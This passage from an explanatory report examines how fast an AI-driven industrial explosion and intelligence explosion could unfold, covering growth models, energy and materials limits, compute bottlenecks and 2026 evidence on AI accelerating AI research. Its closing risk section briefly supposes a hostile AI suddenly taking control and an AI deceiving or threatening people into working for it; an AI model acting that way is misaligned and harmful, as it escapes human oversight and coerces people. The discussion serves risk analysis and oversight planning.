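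Binder therefore also modelled the transition, using 71 broader industries. Output of machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Its growth starts slowly because it needs a lot of equipment and is already a large industry, so diverting resources from other industries helps less. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

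Early investment affects this timetable, but much less than proportionally. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles after about five years if 13% of national output is invested in the automated sector each year, and after about 12 years if only 0.1% is. At the lower rate, the automated sector starts very small, but most of its later growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

Growth could be faster if the automated economy changed its production methods. Binder's central estimate is that the economy would then double every four to eight months, even without new technology. Factories wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over a 30-year machine's life, so the machine's last 20 years would hardly matter.

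Some older methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill with 50 workers might be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five, because it needed less machinery per tonne of steel and robots would make the extra labour cheap. The savings on offices are easy to believe, but the upper end of the range is less certain because it relies partly on the AI model Claude's estimates of how far engineers could simplify each kind of equipment, which are not based on measurements.

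### Energy and raw materials

Oil is the raw material most likely to run short. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy as big as today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and that there isn't enough oil for an economy five times as big. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would greatly damage the climate.

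Full electrification would avoid these limits but would slow growth, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need more equipment for each unit of energy. The table assumes that plants run day and night, and it leaves out construction delays and consumption.

| Energy source | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times as much equipment | 1.2 years |
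| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage, at 2023 costs | 1.9 years |

Four hours of storage wouldn't last through a night, and the model leaves out new power lines, so a solar economy would probably grow more slowly than this. Better batteries would therefore help the industrial explosion more through the electricity grid than through the robots. On the grid, a battery's price and lifetime matter more than its weight.

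Metals are a smaller problem. Getting enough copper for an economy ten times today's size would take about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne, but aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. A shortage of dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that helps motor magnets withstand heat, would affect robots most directly. At ten times today's output, producing it would take about seven times as much equipment per tonne. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use them would perform worse. Overall, Binder expects scarcer ores to lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

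### Construction delays

A factory uses up steel, machines and labour long before it produces anything. Binder's simplest formula for the effect of this delay is

r = g · e^(−rτ)

- g is the growth rate if new equipment started work immediately.
- τ (tau) is the delay in years between using resources to build equipment and putting the equipment to work.
- r is the growth rate with the delay.

The equipment that starts work today comes from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−rτ). Suppose the economy would double every year without a delay, so g is 0.69. With a two-year delay, r is 0.35 and the economy doubles every two years. New equipment arrives at half the rate it would without the delay, because the economy was half its present size two years ago.

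| Doubling time without delay | With a three-month delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 1 month | 2.4 months | 8 months |

Builders use materials throughout a project, so the average delay is about half the construction time. A three-month delay corresponds to six months of construction, which Binder describes as current best practice for large plants. A two-year delay corresponds to four years.

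Construction delays matter more as everything else gets faster. With a two-year delay, an economy whose equipment is 12 times as productive grows only three times as fast. The doubling times in Davidson and Hadshar's series therefore can't keep shrinking unless construction speeds up too.

The formula somewhat overstates how much a delay in constructing buildings slows doubling, because it applies the same delay to everything. In Binder's full model, a two-year delay for buildings alone lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17.

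### What this means for robot components

In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Most of the rest is construction, machinery, metals and other heavy industry. Making robots and computing free would therefore shorten the doubling time by less than a month when plants run day and night, while making them ten times as expensive would lengthen it from 0.88 years to 1.5.

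A tenfold rise in these costs, from $30,000 to $300,000 per robot, would cut the growth rate by about two fifths. That is a moderate slowdown for such a large increase, but Binder goes too far in writing that it would not affect growth significantly.

Fast growth also makes durability less important. If the economy grows by 79% a year, putting $30,000 into a robot means giving up about $24,000 of growth elsewhere each year. Wear adds $3,000 a year if the robot lasts ten years and $30,000 if it lasts one. A robot that wears out ten times as fast therefore costs only about twice as much to own. This is true only if machines can make and fit the replacements without human help.

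What robots can do has a much larger effect, because a job that no robot can do eventually stops growth. Suppose that robots could do everything in a factory except repair one another's hands. The economy could grow only until every available person was repairing hands. Making the hands cheaper would not remove that limit, but a new hand that robots could repair would, even if it cost ten times as much.

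### Testing the assumptions

The most important assumption is full automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. That is a little over four doublings, and Binder thinks AI would probably have automated the last tasks by then. But not everyone could move to the remaining task. If it were specialised repair work that only a quarter of people could learn, output could grow only fivefold.

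Industry averages can also hide a shortage of a particular part. The tables group many products into one industry, so the model treats a dollar's worth of machinery as whatever machinery the economy needs. The model would not show a shortage of reducers, which could hold back robot production in the next few years. Such shortages hardly matter over many doublings, because factories can make more gear-cutting machines just as they make other machines. They matter more during the transition, when some industries have to grow many times faster than the rest.

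Computer chips are a harder case. One reader of the series suggested that chip fabrication could become the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Chip factories are complex and take a long time to build and equip. Binder, replying as djbinder, argued that chips make up a small share of the equipment in an automated economy, and that a bigger chip industry could make up for long waits. This works if companies start building the extra factories years in advance, which is easier in steady growth than at the start of a boom. Binder also acknowledged that the tables could hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry, and had not investigated this in detail.

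The amount of computing that AI workers need is also uncertain. Binder's central figure comes from an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. The tenfold cost test covers only part of this range. If each worker's job took 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, replacing one worker would take more than $300,000 of data centre equipment instead of about $3,300. Binder agrees that much higher requirements could slow growth a great deal, but expects the cost of computing to fall quickly enough that the slowdown wouldn't last.

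Governments might not allow companies to build so fast. Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but probably not prevent it, because the factories could move to another state or country, and any government that refused them would fall behind its rivals. This is a good reason to doubt there would be a permanent worldwide ban, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be. A five-year wait before the first automated factory would postpone everything by five years, whereas a rule that left each finished factory idle for two years awaiting approval would slow every doubling, as in the construction formula.

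Demand could also run out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which criticises earlier models of explosive growth, argues that production ultimately needs consumers, and even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, output would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse.

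Binder answers that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand wouldn't run out for at least three doublings. People also wouldn't have to wait for the benefits, because if the economy reinvested half of its output, both the economy and the goods people received would double every 20 months. After the first few doublings, growth might depend on rivalry between countries, since a country with more factories could build more weapons. Limited demand therefore seems unlikely to stop the first few doublings, but it is a better reason to doubt that the economy would grow a thousandfold.

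*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has shown very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. The calculation doesn't give a date for full automation.

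## Whether physical bottlenecks decide the speed of takeoff

Full automation needs robots that can do nearly every physical job, and parts of those robots, such as durable hands, don't exist yet. This suggests an argument against a fast takeoff:

1. A fast takeoff requires fast physical progress.
2. Physical progress waits for its slowest component.
3. So the slowest component sets the pace of takeoff.

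A component can stop physical progress only while nothing can take its place. If robot hands wear out in two months, a company can keep replacing them, redesign the job for a simple gripper or have a person do it. Poor hands therefore make progress slower and more expensive long before they stop it. The argument that physical bottlenecks decide the speed of takeoff has a bigger weakness, which is its assumption that a fast takeoff requires fast physical progress. Whether it does depends on what is meant by takeoff.

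### Which takeoff needs robots

Davidson measures capability takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Robots do physical tasks, so they affect capability takeoff only if AI needs more or better chips to keep improving and people can't supply those chips fast enough.

Impact takeoff is more closely tied to robots. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes a test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In 2019, output was doubling about every 19 years. Even by this test, takeoff could begin without better robots, because in Davidson's model unlimited thinking could raise output fourfold, or two doublings, with equipment and technology fixed. After that, output can keep doubling only with more machines or better technology.

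### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training of AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

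The software loop alone could drive a software explosion. If that loop is too weak, adding the chip-technology loop could produce an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops together could produce a full-stack explosion. The table gives the group's rough estimates. Effective computing power is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently software uses it.

| Explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible rise in effective computing power |
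|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | Years, to build new chip factories | 90% | 10²³ times |

The chances assume that AI has already automated the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They are higher further down the table because each explosion adds another loop. The evidence for the chip-technology loop is fairly good. Each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, which agrees with the low β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chips. Extra thinking alone would produce fewer doublings.

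A software explosion could happen in existing data centres with people maintaining the equipment, so better motors and batteries would hardly affect it. In an AI-technology explosion, robots could help with chip experiments. Davidson and colleagues count chip research as cognitive work, but they accept that some of the testing has to be physical. A full-stack explosion needs robots for nearly everything, from mining ore to running the finished factory.

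The delays in the loops matter as much as their strength. In a one-year takeoff, AI developers could train four successive generations of models, at three months each. A chip factory that took three years to build wouldn't make any chips in that time. Slow robots therefore couldn't hold back a software explosion that lasted a year, but they could determine what happens if it never starts or soon stops.

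Davidson and colleagues don't expect the slowest part to determine the speed of even a single loop. They expect companies to automate the quick parts first, and the resulting AI could help shorten the slow ones. Some slow parts also contribute little. For example, factories can often start printing a new chip design without delay, whereas an improved printing machine has to be built and installed first. This argument is convincing for chip technology, where progress comes from many sources, but less convincing for a new chip factory, which can't open with an essential machine missing.

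The group finds three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, only the full set of loops is strong enough, so progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates later. In the bumpy one, a software explosion raises effective computing power about a thousandfold and then slows until chips catch up. In the rapid one, software brings at least a millionfold gain within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

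### Whether software can improve by itself

The software loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of research effort, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the loop would accelerate.

AI research also needs experiments. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes computing power. A data centre therefore serves as the laboratory of AI research, and the constant-elasticity formula applies to it as it does to a battery laboratory. If thinking can't replace computing, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

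Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace people with computing. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to computing in response.

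Using the raw amount of computing, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

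An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys 100 times as much per researcher. That gives an elasticity of 2, which is a large response to the price. But if the company's models have also become 100 times as big, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much. The company has paid the higher price without cutting back, which suggests that its researchers can't do without the experiments.

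The right measure depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in big models. If they can, they can test many ideas with little computing, and choosing carefully which ideas to test saves a lot more. If some methods work only at full size, the number of full-size experiments matters more.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The high estimate falls to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1, when computing prices are calculated another way.

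Besides experiments, limits on AI's capability and efficiency could slow takeoff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that AI systems doing research have to be capable and efficient enough to run in large numbers. If AI can do 90% of research tasks, running more copies soon leaves people's work on the other 10% as the bottleneck. If AI can do every task but a company has only enough chips for a few copies, research doesn't speed up much either.

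Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide ranges that extend below 1. A return has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. An explosion followed in 49% of simulations. The model doesn't include computing for experiments, so the true chance of an explosion is lower if experiments are hard to replace.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how much AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to sustain itself. Each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9%, based on engineers' reports. By that estimate, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, though they thought the feedback loop between AI capabilities and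 AI research was getting stronger.

### Evidence from late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

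METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the removed parts included the analysis of bottlenecks.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities depend on algorithms and on training computing, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, thinking must have increased four- to ninefold, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because easy ideas run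 out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelvefold.

These figures can also be used to test how serious the shortage of experiments is. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the number of experiments is fixed, no amount of thinking could more than double research output. A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would reach or exceed that limit. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the strongest bottleneck views are wrong but that computing could still become a bottleneck later.

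The number of experiments probably wasn't fixed, though. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing doubles too. Allowing for the extra computing cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Some of what looks like a software loop would then depend on a physical input, although ordinary chip factories supplied it without advanced robots.

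Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. That length had been doubling about every four months. Progress stayed exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

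Original research is also difficult for current models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

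The gap between these results and METR's could mean that the acceleration is narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could get ever better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at the wider range of work the economy needs. Such a narrow explosion might not even produce good control software for robots.

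Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Davidson, more cautiously, considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

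### Broad automation first

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 review of explosive growth, thinks a software-only explosion is unlikely. Erdil expects the important feedback to come from automating many kinds of work and reinvesting the proceeds in chips, machines and better production methods. If that is right, AI's capability and impact would rise together, and a lack of good robot hands could delay both.

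An engineer's essay, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, questions whether the physical side has to be slow. Skilled work accounts for much of the price of complex equipment. A hospital MRI scanner can cost over $1 million largely because specialists make its magnet in small numbers using expensive equipment. If skilled labour cost nothing, the world's stock of equipment could grow faster than it ever has. The essay compares this with South Korea, whose stock grew by about 13% a year at its peak, fast enough to double in under six years.

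This is a good reply to anyone who treats past growth rates as a limit, but skilled labour includes manual work. If AI designed the magnet for free and people still had to assemble and test it, their work would remain expensive and scarce. The essay therefore answers Erdil only if robots can do the manual work, which again raises the question of hardware.

Another possibility lies between software alone and broad automation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company can use rising revenue to buy more chips, even if AI has little effect on the economy as a whole. This already happens, and it can continue as long as chip makers can expand using human workers.

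### Gradual adoption

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and argue that adoption can only go as fast as people and organisations change. Electric motors, for example, took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in driving, developers also have to test a system in the real world and extend its use step by step.

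Economic data fit this view so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 signs of explosive growth in the American economy. By mid-2026, two showed strong evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence, and seven showed no clear evidence either way. The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff, and growth in output and productivity was close to normal.

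One of the 12 is directly relevant to robots that build robots. It measures the share of a product's price that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100% if machines could reproduce themselves without people. In electronics, it was flat or falling slightly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, building sites and other places where errors can hurt people. It is weaker for AI research, where developers can often test an improvement by running it, and can use their own models to train better ones without waiting for the rest of the economy. The electric motor is also an imperfect comparison because AI could help plan the new factory, although somebody would still have to rebuild it.

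### Ways around missing hardware

The opposite view is that a superintelligence would work around a missing part rather than wait for it. Kokotajlo relies on this kind of ingenuity when he forecasts production of a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

An AI that could compare millions of designs would surely find some workarounds. But a workaround such as a new factory layout still needs machines, construction and testing, so it replaces one delay with another, hopefully shorter one. Nobody can estimate how much shorter without knowing the workaround.

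A superhuman AI could break into computer systems, plan military operations or influence politics without robots, using equipment that already exists. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI out of almost all of the economy, so AI has close to zero economic impact until a hostile AI suddenly takes control.

### Four cases

The table combines the two main uncertainties. The software loop is strong if it can keep accelerating without more chips. Robot hardware is limiting if robots can't do most physical work even with excellent control.

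| Software loop | Robot hardware | Capability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Good enough | Rises within months or a few years | Follows over several years as factories expand |
| Strong | Limiting | Rises just as fast | Jumps at first, then waits for better hardware |
| Weak | Good enough | Rises steadily, then faster once robots build chip factories | Rises along with capability |
| Weak | Limiting | Rises as fast as people can add chips and ideas | Rises slowly |

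**Strong software, good hardware.** Suppose AI becomes superhuman a year after it automates AI research, and demand for robots then surges. On Epoch's figures, factories would be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years later, in year 4. If output doubled every year after that, it would pass a billion a year around year 11. Epoch's forecast leaves out superintelligent management, which could shorten this considerably. Capability takeoff would be fast, and impact takeoff would be slower but still far faster than the industrial revolution.

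**Strong software, limiting hardware.** AI capability would still become superhuman in year 1. Suppose robots then needed a hand that lasts ten years, each design took nearly a year to test, and the third design succeeded. Production would reach Epoch's range in year 7 instead of year 4. In the meantime, AI could do remote work and direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar guess could raise physical output about tenfold. The delay would be longer if the missing part needed a scientific discovery, and shorter if a simple gripper were enough.

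**Weak software, good hardware.** Davidson thinks automating AI research would still make progress two to three times as fast, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating. Further acceleration would have to come from more and better chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth happened without robot builders, so robots would have to improve on a pace that is already fast. New chip factories take years to build, so the difference might not show until several years after robots started building them. Better components would matter most in this case, because they would speed up the growth of capability as well as impact.

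**Weak software, limiting hardware.** In this case, the argument at the start of the section is right about both takeoffs. AI would need more chips to keep accelerating, but robots couldn't build the factories, so people would have to build them at roughly their usual speed. Capability would still grow, because people are already adding computing power quickly, but a full takeoff could take decades.

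The two uncertainties are linked. A strong software loop would provide far better designers for robot hands, so the hardware would be less likely to remain a bottleneck for long. With a weak loop, robots would still need better control as well as better hands. Regulation could slow any of the four.

### What a gap would mean for risk

The gap between AI's capabilities and their impact would be widest if AI rapidly improved its own software while hardware limited what it could do in the physical world. This gap could be hard to notice from outside. Shops and building sites would look much as they did before, while a few companies ran AI systems more capable than any person. The *Takeoff speeds report* warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities. In that case, governments that waited for growth figures or rising robot sales would act too late.

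Faster capability growth also leaves less time to learn from accidents with weaker systems and to do safety research on systems similar to the dangerous ones. It could concentrate power too. Davidson and colleagues expect the owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States, to control a software explosion. A full-stack explosion would involve many more companies, as well as countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

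The lack of robots would give people some protection, because an AI would still need human technicians for electricity and repairs. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long that dependence would last. But the AI could still get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. The physical delay would help mainly by giving governments and companies time to respond, if they knew that AI capability had already taken off.

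If hardware were good but software weak, the order could be reversed, and robots might take over many physical jobs before AI became superhuman at research. This early disruption would give societies more warning before the most dangerous systems arrived, but those systems would also have more machines to use.

Outsiders would need information from inside the companies to detect a hidden capability takeoff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing between uses. The first and last measurements could reveal a strengthening software loop well before robot shipments changed. Their value depends on independent checks, which Anthropic says it plans to allow.
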